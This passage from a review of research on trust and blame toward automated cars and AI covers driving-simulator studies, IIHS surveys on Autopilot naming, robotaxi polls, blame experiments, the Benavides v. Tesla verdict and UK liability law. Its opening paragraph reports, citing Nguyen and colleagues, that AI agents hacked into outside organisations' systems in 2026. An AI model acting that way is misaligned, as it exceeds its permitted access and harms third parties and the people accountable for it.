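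Saying that an AI chose a harmful action can also be accurate. Nguyen and colleagues note that in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems. If an agent chooses such a method itself, saying "the user did it" would be misleading, and calling the agent a mere tool could distract from how its developer trained and tested it. Some philosophers might go further and argue that an agent that can state a rule, follow it and correct itself meets part of Malle and colleagues' standard for blame. Whether such an agent understands the rule is as disputed as whether language models have beliefs.

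Blaming an AI is most clearly a mistake when it leads people to excuse someone who could and should have prevented the harm. This happens, but the experiments do not show that it has to. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the AI's blame at 68 and its developer's at 82 for the same hacking. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected the developers to pay more.

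## What drivers and passengers believe an automated car does

The people in the blame experiments mostly read about an AI that had already done harm. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) studied an earlier stage, when people are deciding how far to trust a machine. They put 100 people (average age 26) in a driving simulator and randomly assigned each to one of three cars.

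### A car called Iris

The first group drove an ordinary car. The second group's car could control its own steering and speed when they pressed buttons on the wheel. An experimenter explained these features, suggested when to use them and described what was about to happen. The third group had the same automated car, but the researchers called it Iris and referred to it as female, and a recorded human voice read almost the same script in place of the experimenter.

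After about six minutes of driving, participants answered eight questions about trust, such as how safe they would feel if they owned the car and how willing they were to give up control to it. Four other questions measured how much of a mind they thought the car had, including how smart it was and how well it could anticipate events.

They then drove a second course, which ended when another car pulled out and hit theirs. Only one person, in the ordinary car, avoided the crash. The researchers reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer, so they compared each person's heart rate in the 20 seconds after the collision with an earlier baseline. 42 students also watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked. The measure of calmness below combines the heart rate and startle ratings, and the numbers are differences in standard deviations.

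| Measure | Iris, compared with the unnamed automated car | Unnamed automated car, compared with the ordinary car |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like mental capacities | Higher (0.65) | Higher (1.44) |
| Trust, by questionnaire | No clear difference | Higher (0.98) |
| Calmness in the crash | Higher (0.68) | No clear difference |
| All trust measures combined | Higher (0.48) | Higher (0.93) |
| Blame for the car and its makers | Lower (0.44) | Higher (1.29) |

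Waytz and colleagues conclude that people trust technology more when it seems to have a human-like mind. They also write that people with Iris reported more trust than people with the unnamed car, but the difference on the questionnaire alone was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the evidence that Iris increased trust therefore comes from how calm people were, and a friendly voice might relax someone without making her think the car drives well. Heart rate and startle were also only weakly correlated (0.28), so they may not have measured the same thing.

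The comparison with the ordinary car is less informative, because participants rated how far they trusted that car to drive when they had just driven it themselves. The questions about mind are also ambiguous. A person can call a car smart and good at planning a route because it has good navigation software, without thinking it has a mind.

Iris differed from the other automated car in name, gender and voice, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Each group had only about 33 people, and nobody could get hurt. Iris never made a driving mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have kept trusting it after one.

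Later research on other machines gives some reason to expect a weaker effect today. If Heyselaar is right that people respond socially to technology only while it is new, a talking car should influence drivers less if they have had voice assistants for years. Making a machine more human-like can also lower trust, as Chen and colleagues' companion video did for language models. But that video made language models seem more able to feel, while the questions about Iris were mostly about anticipating and planning, which are useful in a driver. Passengers would probably find a car less reassuring if it expressed feelings such as nervousness.

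### Less blame for Iris

Although the crash was clearly the other driver's fault, people with either automated car blamed their own car more than people with the ordinary car did. People with the automated car named Iris blamed it less than people with the unnamed one did. The blame measure combined answers to six questions, some about the car and some about its designers and the company, including whether the car should be destroyed and whether its engineer should be punished.

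Waytz and colleagues explain their result by arguing that Iris seemed more competent, and that we do not hold a competent driver responsible when someone else hits her. This might not apply if the car had caused the crash, which the simulator did not test. Kawai and colleagues describe a human-like robot that got more blame for its failure. Both results make sense if people blame a machine that seems capable less when somebody else is at fault and more when it fails by itself.

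### Drivers who expect too much

Waytz and colleagues wanted to know how to make people trust automated cars enough to use them. With partial automation, too much trust is often more dangerous than too little, because the driver has to supervise the car throughout. Participants in the simulator looked away from the road less than 3% of the time in either automated car, but they drove for only a few minutes and knew researchers were studying them.

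Many owners do not know what their cars can do. In a quiz that MIT and the market research firm J.D. Power gave to 4,000 car owners, most thought that driver assistance technology made a car a "fully automated self driving vehicle", according to Streetsblog's *Most drivers don't know the difference between AVs and driver assistance tech* (2021). Some may only have been confused about the term, since a driver can call her car self-driving and still watch the road.

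The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested whether product names add to the confusion. In 2018 it telephoned 2,005 drivers and asked each about two of five partial automation systems, chosen at random. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports that drivers were most likely to consider every behaviour in the survey safe when the system was called "Autopilot". According to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. The figures for taking a nap were 6% and 3%.

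The interviewers gave only the names, without car brands or descriptions, and assigned them at random, so the difference must come from the names themselves or from what people already knew about them. Tesla's Autopilot was probably the most famous of the five in 2018, so its reputation may have mattered as well as the comparison with an aircraft. Tesla objected, in a statement quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla’s Autopilot feature were found to be especially common*, that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot. That is a fair objection if the 48% is used to estimate how many Tesla drivers are confused. But the survey still found that the name gives other people the wrong idea, and some of them may later buy or borrow a Tesla.

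Names can also make a system seem less capable than it is. Cadillac's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, but only 27% of people surveyed thought this would be safe, according to the car news site InsideEVs.

### What regular users do

A later IIHS survey addresses Tesla's objection more directly because all its respondents regularly used partial automation in their own cars. The sample sizes below come from *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), and the other figures come from IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

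| System | Users surveyed | Hands-free driving allowed | Comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 200 | Yes | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 202 | No | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 202 | No | 12% |

Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do things like eating or texting while the automation was on than while driving unassisted.

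The name alone cannot explain these differences. "Super Cruise" suggested much less to the public than "Autopilot" did, yet its users were the most likely to treat the car as self-driving. IIHS also points to the systems' design and advertising, such as television commercials for Super Cruise in which drivers clapped along to a song. Sitting for an hour with her hands in her lap while the car steers probably influences a driver more than the name on the dashboard does. The owners also differed, as most Super Cruise users were men over 50, while about half of ProPILOT users were women.

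IIHS takes the figures as a sign that users poorly understand the technology's limits, but people can be comfortable treating a car as self-driving without believing that it is. Many users had needed to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they knew they shouldn't, so they had direct evidence of the limits. They may have judged that the risk was small, as people do when they drive too fast, so better knowledge would not necessarily change their behaviour.

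IIHS's next survey found an even clearer gap between what drivers believe their systems do and what the systems do. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online study of 1,260 owners. Owners watched a video of a driver steering slightly within the lane and were asked what their own system would do. Most owners of each company's cars thought it would keep helping. Ford's and Nissan's systems do, but Tesla's and General Motors' stop, so many Tesla and General Motors owners were wrong.

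Owners then watched a video in which they came up behind a pickup truck whose trailer was weaving in and out of its lane. Those whose systems actually did keep helping were 48% less likely than the others to say they would leave their hands off the wheel. The two groups had similar beliefs about their systems but different habits. This may be because drivers learn not to touch the wheel when doing so switches the system off, since reactivating it is a nuisance. They can learn this without being able to explain how the system works. However, the owners had chosen their own cars, and they only said what they would do.

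Observing drivers on the road avoids the second problem. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports on a study with MIT's AgeLab, in which ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. After a month, they were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the start, and more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, though ten drivers are too few to make the exact figures reliable. IIHS attributes the change to growing trust, but habit or boredom could produce the same behaviour.

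By 2026, many people inside and outside the industry thought that the marketing of driver assistance could mislead. In a report by Economist Enterprise, supported by the brake manufacturer Brembo, two-thirds of 1,022 mobility professionals in ten markets thought that some carmakers' advertising overstated what these systems could do. *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (Li, 2026) adds that 30% considered misunderstanding or misuse of the systems the leading cause of road safety problems, though this figure reflects professional opinion rather than crash data. *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, published by hi-tech.ua, reports a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans in which 81% agreed that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" might mislead people.

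### The public's doubts about driverless cars

While some drivers expect too much of partial automation, most people are wary of cars that need no driver. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 71% of US adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In a Marist Poll survey, 56% of respondents said they were unlikely to try a service such as Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company (Marist Poll, 2025, *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi*).

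Most US adults also think driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 US adults, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 7% thought a driverless car was. Whether the majority is right depends on which company's cars they had in mind, because driverless cars may differ in safety as much as human drivers do.

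The trend in Americans' attitudes to driverless cars is unclear. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports that the share of Americans who told Gallup that fully driverless vehicles were the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025. But YouGov found that enthusiasm for driverless cars rose from 25% in September 2025 to 32% in May 2026. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them considered using it. As with AI in general, people can become more willing to use a product without thinking better of it.

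People also object to driverless taxis for reasons other than safety. In the March 2026 survey, 42% of Americans said they would refuse to use robotaxis even if these were completely safe, and another 22% ruled them out entirely. Some of these people may not have accepted the premise of complete safety. But in YouGov's May poll, 59% named the loss of drivers' jobs as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions.

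### Other countries, and trains

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026) found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that their greatest fear was job losses. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 85% would choose a human-driven taxi over a driverless one if the price and convenience were the same.

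Londoners are warier of self-driving cars than of self-driving trains. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. Most were uncomfortable with self-driving cars, although YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that they tended to expect these to become as safe as human-driven ones one day. Driving a train on rails involves far fewer decisions than driving a car in traffic. Londoners have also been riding the Docklands Light Railway since 1987, and its trains normally run without a driver but with a member of staff on board.

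A much larger comparison suggests that nationality explains little of the variation in people's attitudes. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed surveys of more than 41,000 adults in 29 countries. On average, 57% were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, answering 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and those in the Philippines were the least comfortable. But for this and two other questions about AI, differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes. Some of the interviews took place as early as 2022, before many people had seen a robotaxi.

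### Safe from what?

People in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, distinguish between kinds of safety. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents, conducted between February and May 2026. Only 9% considered driverless vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. But 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft rides with a human driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%.

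A robotaxi has an advantage on harassment because it has no driver who could mean harm. A single question about whether people "trust" robotaxis would combine this advantage with their doubts about the driving. According to the study, residents may be worried about how other drivers will react to Waymo's technology rather than about the technology itself.

### Does riding in one build trust?

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more positive about them. In the Pew survey, 40% of those who had ridden in one were extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala found a similar gap among 8,567 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026. Among past riders, 72% would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others.

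Batur and Pendyala's survey questioned people only once, so it cannot establish their claim that experience "strongly shapes attitudes". Riders also differed from non-riders to begin with. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden, and people with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely as those with some college education or an associate degree.

Their figures also allow a rough check on whether choice alone could produce the gap. About 7% of adults had ridden, so comfortable riders made up about 5% of all adults (72% of 7%), and comfortable non-riders made up about 20% (21% of 93%). So about one in five comfortable adults had taken a ride, compared with about one in forty of the rest. Because few people pay for a taxi that frightens them, these numbers would be plausible even if riding had never changed anybody's mind.

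Comparing cities avoids part of this problem, since most people don't choose where to live because of robotaxis. InsideEVs reports that 30% of parents in areas with Waymo would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% elsewhere. Seeing the cars every day, or knowing people who use them, may be reassuring. But Waymo chose which cities to enter, and their residents may already have been keener on new technology. The low ratings in Los Angeles suggest that having the cars nearby is not enough to reassure people.

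The study of Volvo drivers followed the same people for a month, so who chose to take part cannot explain its results. It suggests that experience changes what people do, at least with partial automation. Researchers could study robotaxis in a similar way by giving free rides to randomly selected people and questioning everyone before and afterwards.

Experience may also affect only some attitudes. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, past riders were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. But three in four people wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and past riders wanted this about as much as everyone else.

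Estimates of how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car range from 4% to 10%. The lower figure comes from YouGov's May poll and the higher one from a Gallup poll seven months earlier, although the number can only have grown between the two. Differences between the samples probably explain some of the gap. Some people may also have counted a ride in a friend's Tesla, since many car owners confuse driver assistance with self-driving.

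### Who is in control of a robotaxi?

Few surveys cover what people think is driving a robotaxi, but people's worries provide some clues. When YouGov offered a list of possible disadvantages of driverless taxis, 53% of respondents chose difficulty handling unexpected situations and 36% chose limited ability to adjust the route. Only 13% chose overly cautious driving. These answers fit a view of the car as a machine that follows its instructions well until something unusual happens. People who see the car this way distrust it because it seems too little like an agent, much as Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines that seemed unable to think or feel. However, because respondents chose from a list, the poll doesn't show what they would have said unprompted.

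Pedestrians have to judge what the car will do. About one in five people in Batur and Pendyala's survey said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. In YouGov's poll, 11% thought a driverless car was safer to meet at a crosswalk, while 61% thought a car with an average driver was safer. A pedestrian can make eye contact with a human driver, but may feel that no one has noticed her when the car is empty.

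Operators such as Waymo employ remote staff who can send guidance to a car that is stuck, for example at a closed road, while its software continues to control the steering and brakes. A passenger who has heard about these staff might wrongly conclude that one of them was steering all along, like the 6% of respondents in the Searchlight poll who thought a human wrote a chatbot's answers. A passenger who has never heard of them might credit the software alone for solving a problem that a person helped to solve.

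Little direct evidence shows how learning about remote staff affects trust. Many people want human backup. In the March 2026 survey, 84% of Americans opposed removing the driver or safety operator, and 49% of those in YouGov's May poll considered the lack of human assistance a disadvantage of driverless taxis. Remote staff might reassure some of them, particularly those worried about unexpected situations. But a remote adviser cannot grab the wheel, so she offers less than these people seem to want. People who already trust the car might instead trust it less, taking the staff as evidence that it cannot cope alone. The way people find out could also matter, since they may see remote staff as a safety feature if they hear about them before their first ride, but may think the information was hidden from them if they learn it from a news story about a stranded car.

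## Blame after automated car crashes and its effect on acceptance

In May 2016, a truck turned across the path of a Tesla on Autopilot. Neither the driver nor the software braked, and the driver died. A rumour soon spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but further investigation found no evidence for it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) examines whether people generally blame the human when a human and a machine both fail.

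### Two drivers in one car

The researchers asked Americans to judge vignettes about cars with two drivers. The main driver drives, while the backup driver watches and should correct any mistakes. Each can be a human or a machine. A car with a machine as main driver and a human as backup resembles a Tesla on Autopilot. With the roles reversed, it resembles a car with Toyota's Guardian system, which can override a human driver in an emergency.

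In some vignettes, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup driver intervened and steered into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup driver about 60 points more than the main driver on a scale from 0 to 100. It made no clear difference whether the backup driver was a human or a machine.

In other vignettes, the main driver headed straight for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to intervene. Participants blamed the machine less than the human, although both had made a mistake. In the second study, the machine's combined score for blame and causal responsibility was 76 when it drove alone, 60 when it had a human backup, and 49 when it was the backup to a human. Some participants rated the company instead of the car.

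The machine's score seems to have dropped because the other driver was human, not simply because there was another driver. In the first study, a machine scored 68 when it shared the car with another machine, 57 as main driver with a human backup, and 53 as backup to a human. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

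People may prefer to explain a death by a person's choice when someone present could have chosen differently. If so, they blame the machine less because it seems less like an agent. The experiments did not test this.

### Why the gap shrank

The researchers later ran two more studies of crashes in which both drivers had made a mistake. The table shows how many more points of blame the human received than the machine when they shared the driving.

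| Study | What participants read | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2017) | Short descriptions of a crash | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 (2017) | Short descriptions of a crash | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 (2016) | Dilemmas in which the car must hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 (January 2019) | A mock newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 (March 2019) | A mock newspaper article | 2,000 | 2.6 |

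The third study differs from the others because somebody dies whatever the drivers do, so it is less obvious that they made a mistake. Its result also depends on which participants are included. In the 2018 version of the paper, the gap was 2.3 points and not statistically significant, but it became significant after the researchers left out participants who had rated the car's programmer.

For the fourth study, the researchers made the vignettes look like news. Each participant read about only one crash and rated only blame, whereas earlier participants had also read about a wrong intervention. The gap fell by about a third, but the study can't show which of these changes caused this.

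The fifth study repeated the fourth with different people. Participants in the first four came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. In the first two studies, their median age was 32 or 33 and more than half had a degree. YouGov recruited the fifth study's participants to match the US population. Their median age was 49, and 30% had a degree. The gap fell from 10.7 points to 2.6, and the change in sample is the only obvious reason.

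An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, after the earlier studies and before the last two. The news may have made people more critical of automated cars, but it can't explain the drop between January and March 2019.

With 2,000 participants, even a gap of 2.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance, and most demographic groups leaned the same way, but the difference is small. The best estimate is that Americans blame the human and the machine almost equally when both fail. The 17-point gap may apply mainly to younger people who do online tasks.

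### When the automated car gets more blame

Other researchers have found that people blame automated cars more than human drivers. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 participants. Each participant read five or six stories about crashes in which the driver was always a human or always a machine.

The researchers expected people to make allowances for what is hard for each kind of driver, human or machine. A machine should handle a split-second decision well, for example, but might handle an unusual situation badly, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. In the second study, people blamed drivers less for mistakes in difficult situations. The average blame score was 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. But people blamed machines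 more than humans in novel and complex situations. The result for simple situations was inconclusive.

People blamed machines more than human drivers, but not because they thought machines drove better. When asked afterwards, they considered a mistake slightly more likely when a machine was driving. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard. In support, they note that participants who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, although trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame. If people blamed the cars mainly out of distrust, we would expect the opposite.

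*Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports a similar bias in dilemmas where any choice causes harm. Participants judged the same actions more permissible when a human driver took them, possibly because people can easily imagine being the driver and having a fraction of a second to decide.

These findings conflict less with those of Awad and colleagues than they seem to. In the stories Franklin and colleagues used, each car had one driver, so no human supervisor shared the blame with the machine. People can blame a machine driving alone more than they would blame a human driver for the same mistake, and still blame a machine less than the human supervising it.

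*Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns in one experiment. Each of 988 UK adults was assigned to read about an AI with one of three roles, then rated how much they would blame the human and the AI for a failure.

| Role of the AI | What went wrong | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The AI miscalculated, and the human relied on this and misjudged | AI |
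| Trainee | The AI misjudged, and the human supervisor did not intervene | Human |
| Manager | The AI misjudged while in full control | AI |

The trainee's failure closely matches the case where a machine is the main driver and the backup driver fails to intervene, and the result is the same. The tool's failure need not contradict Awad and colleagues' finding that participants blamed a machine least when a human was driving. Their backup machine had only failed to correct a human's mistake, while this tool had caused one. People seem to care both who made the original error and who could have stopped it.

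Participants blamed the human about as much when the AI was in full control as when it was only a tool, even though the human had nothing to do in the first case. This makes the experiment harder to interpret, because some participants may have been rating human drivers in general.

Blame also depends on what people think each kind of driver can foresee. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* describes six crash scenarios. In five, people blamed an automated vehicle more than a human driver, but in the sixth they blamed the human much more. A follow-up experiment traced this to how much better a human could have foreseen the incident. For example, a human driver who sees a ball roll into the road might expect a child to run after it, but people may not expect software to make that connection.

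When a human and a machine act independently, the difference in how people blame them may disappear. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed whichever one had violated a norm, and treated machines neither more leniently nor more harshly than humans. This is consistent with the earlier experiments' results for wrong interventions, where only one driver had made a mistake.

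### Responsibility without control

Supervising a machine is difficult because people's attention wanders when they have nothing to do. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take this into account. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly signalled its driver to take over. The driver failed to take over, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying full attention, he had been reading the news on the car's screen, or his mind had wandered to his holiday plans.

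Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame the driver less for that or shift any blame to the manufacturer. They gave the driver over 50 points more responsibility than either the car or its manufacturer. They blamed drivers about equally whether their minds had wandered or they had chosen to read.

This is a problem for the path model of blame, which predicts that people will blame someone less for an accident if that person was less able to prevent it. Participants may have reasoned that the driver should have stayed alert in the first place. That reasoning would be fair to the driver who read the news, but it is harder to justify for one whose mind wandered, because people don't usually choose to daydream.

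People hold humans less responsible as cars become more automated. *Human and machine drivers* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2023) describes a survey of 1,657 people in more than one country about crashes modelled on the Uber case. The human in each crash was a supervisor, a backup driver or only a passenger. According to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026), people held the human less responsible when the car was more automated, partly because the human seemed to have less control.

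People hold the user of a driverless car partly responsible for a crash even when the user has no control over the driving. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them was driving, and the vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way in each case. Across seven experiments with 2,668 people, participants held the owner and the robotaxi passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger because they expected people who use a driverless car to have foreseen what might happen. They did not think that the owner or the robotaxi passenger had more control over the driving.

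A robotaxi passenger might find this unfair, since she knows no more about the car's software than about a taxi driver's eyesight. The experiments included participants from China and South Korea, so the result might differ where robotaxis are much more or much less familiar.

### When supervising is the job

People seem to expect more of someone whose job is to supervise. After the Uber crash, only the test driver faced criminal charges. *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports an analysis of public comments on the case and an experiment with similar vignettes. People held a test driver more responsible than the car's manufacturer, but they held an ordinary driver and the manufacturer equally responsible. The equal split resembles the result of Awad and colleagues' largest study.

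Professionals may also apply this standard to themselves. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. They told the staff to assume that the crew would not need to touch the steering wheel or pedals.

| Most responsible | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
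| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

Respondents trusted the ambulance less in emergencies, when other road users are less predictable, but 30 of the 34 held the same party responsible whether or not it was an emergency. Those who chose the crew in both situations gave it about 85% of the responsibility.

These respondents work on ambulance crews, so they were accepting responsibility themselves. They may think that whoever is on duty is responsible for the vehicle, even when an automated system is driving. But the survey did not specify whether the crew could have intervened, and some respondents may have assumed that they could. It also covered only one fire station, and just one respondent had ever used a highly automated driving service.

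### The look of the car

A car's appearance can also affect how much people blame it. In *From Cute to Incompetent*, Messer, Pape and colleagues showed people cars with different fronts. Participants found one with large headlights and a small grille childlike. They held this car less responsible for an accident than a standard design if it needed a human ready to take over, but more responsible if it was fully automated.

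The researchers suggest this is because a childlike car seems well-meaning when a human is in charge, but incapable when it has to drive itself. Waytz and colleagues found that people blamed a car less when it had a name and a human voice, which may have made it seem competent. Human-like features may therefore protect a car from blame only if they make it seem able to drive.

### A real jury

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami reached a verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when his car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend.

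The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla owed about $243 million in total and said it would appeal.

This crash resembles the missed interventions in the experiments, since neither the car nor its driver braked in time. Tesla disputed that description, arguing that the driver had overridden the car's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. Like most participants in the experiments, the jurors put more blame on the human.

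The size of the difference is harder to compare, because participants in Awad and colleagues' studies rated each driver separately, while the jurors had to divide 100%. If we convert the ratings for cars like Autopilot into shares, the human gets about 56% of the blame in the first study and 51% in the last. The jury gave the driver a larger share than either of these, but it knew he had been reaching for his phone, while the study participants had no such explanation for the human's mistake.

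Awad and colleagues had warned that juries might be too lenient to push manufacturers to improve their cars. The split of fault fits this warning, but the damages do not, because more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed was punitive and did not depend on its share of the fault. Jurors can evidently place most of the blame on a driver and still want to punish the company severely.

One verdict can't show how juries usually decide. In 2023, two California juries found in Tesla's favour in other Autopilot cases. The Miami jurors also heard evidence about Tesla's design and marketing for about three weeks, whereas participants in experiments read a few sentences. The driver had already settled with the families and was not a defendant, so the jurors may have found it easier to assign him a large share of the blame. The verdict also doesn't show whether they thought of Autopilot as something that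 made a decision or as a defective product, because the law allowed them to blame the company but not the car.

### How safe is safe enough?

Blame could affect whether people accept automated cars, most directly if they expect to be blamed themselves. One of the Japanese fire staff was unwilling to use automated driving if drivers might be held responsible for crashes while it was on. Owners and passengers of driverless cars might feel the same if they knew how others would judge them. But the fire staff member's comment is only one person's view, and the experiments on blame did not test whether blame changes people's willingness to ride.

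A smaller study also suggests that people want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers, which fits the idea that they hold machines to a higher standard. Mei and colleagues asked 301 people in the UK how much safer than a human an AI driver would have to be before they would travel with it. On average, they wanted it to be safer than 72% of human drivers. When asked about incidents, they wanted it to prevent 71% of those that average drivers cause. Such a car would have 29 incidents for every 100 that average drivers have, making it about 3.4 times as safe.

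This is within the range that Mei and colleagues cite from earlier research, two to five times as safe. Franklin and colleagues cite what seems to be the same research as evidence that people want cars to be "multiple orders of magnitude safer", or at least a hundred times. The lower range is much more plausible. Even so, the figures of 72% and 71% may be less precise than they look. The two questions are very different, so people may just have picked a high number on each scale.

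Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, trace people's demands for extremely safe automated cars partly to algorithm aversion and partly to their belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she drives better than 70% of people would, by her own estimate, take a greater risk in a car only slightly safer than average than by driving herself, and would gain little from a car safer than 72% of drivers.

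If automated cars were twice as safe as human drivers but people refused to use them until they were four times as safe, some people would die in crashes that the cars could have prevented. Demanding such a large margin may still be rational, because passengers can't check a company's safety figures themselves, and a car that seems twice as safe on today's evidence may turn out to be less safe on unfamiliar roads.

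### After a crash makes the news

Franklin and colleagues point out that the few crashes involving automated cars receive far more news coverage than the cars' successful journeys or human drivers' crashes. People who follow the news therefore hear very little about how often automated cars drive safely.

A failure may also damage trust more when no human is involved. Mei and colleagues cite research in which people immediately lost trust in a fully automated car after a malfunction, but not in a car whose driver had to be ready to take over. When a human shares control, people can blame the human and still trust the car. This would help companies that sell partial automation, but it could also leave buyers trusting a system that had contributed to a crash.

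In Mei and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their trust again after learning that the cause of a failure had been fixed. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust in human drivers fell from about 7.7 to 6.7, and trust in AI drivers fell from about 5.9 to 4.7. Trust in AI drivers ended up much lower mainly because it had started lower. It also fell slightly more, which fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human. However, the difference is small, and these participants only imagined the failure.

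### Deciding in advance who is responsible

Governments can regulate without waiting for juries or public opinion to decide who is responsible. Before the 1960s, US carmakers largely escaped liability for crash injuries to a car's occupants, because blame went to drivers. Manufacturers designed cars to protect occupants only when regulation made them do so. Awad and colleagues recommend federal rules for cars with shared control for a similar reason.

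Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for self-driving vehicles in advance of any crash. Each vehicle the government authorises as self-driving must have a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. She must still take over if the car signals her to in good time, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, as with a robotaxi, a licensed operator takes on these duties.

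Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective before being paid.

The 2024 Act also requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, but it may still fall short of what Mei and colleagues' participants wanted. The government has said it aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

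Beijing's own rules, which took effect in April 2025, make manufacturers mainly responsible for the quality of their vehicles, and the companies that run robotaxis or driverless trucks responsible for operating them, according to CleanTechnica (2025). A US proposal would go further and replace injury lawsuits with a compensation fund that manufacturers pay for. Robert Rabin, one of the people behind the proposal, argues in Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets* that courts will struggle to identify defects in such complex engineering.

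Rules like these could reassure people who worry about being punished for a machine's mistake, but they can't stop neighbours or newspapers from blaming the owner of a driverless car. The British immunity also doesn't cover someone who supervises a partially automated system like Autopilot, because that person is still legally the driver. They remain responsible for the driving, even though Beckers and colleagues' participants recognised how hard it can be to take over in time.

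## Measures meant to correct misunderstanding, and whether they work

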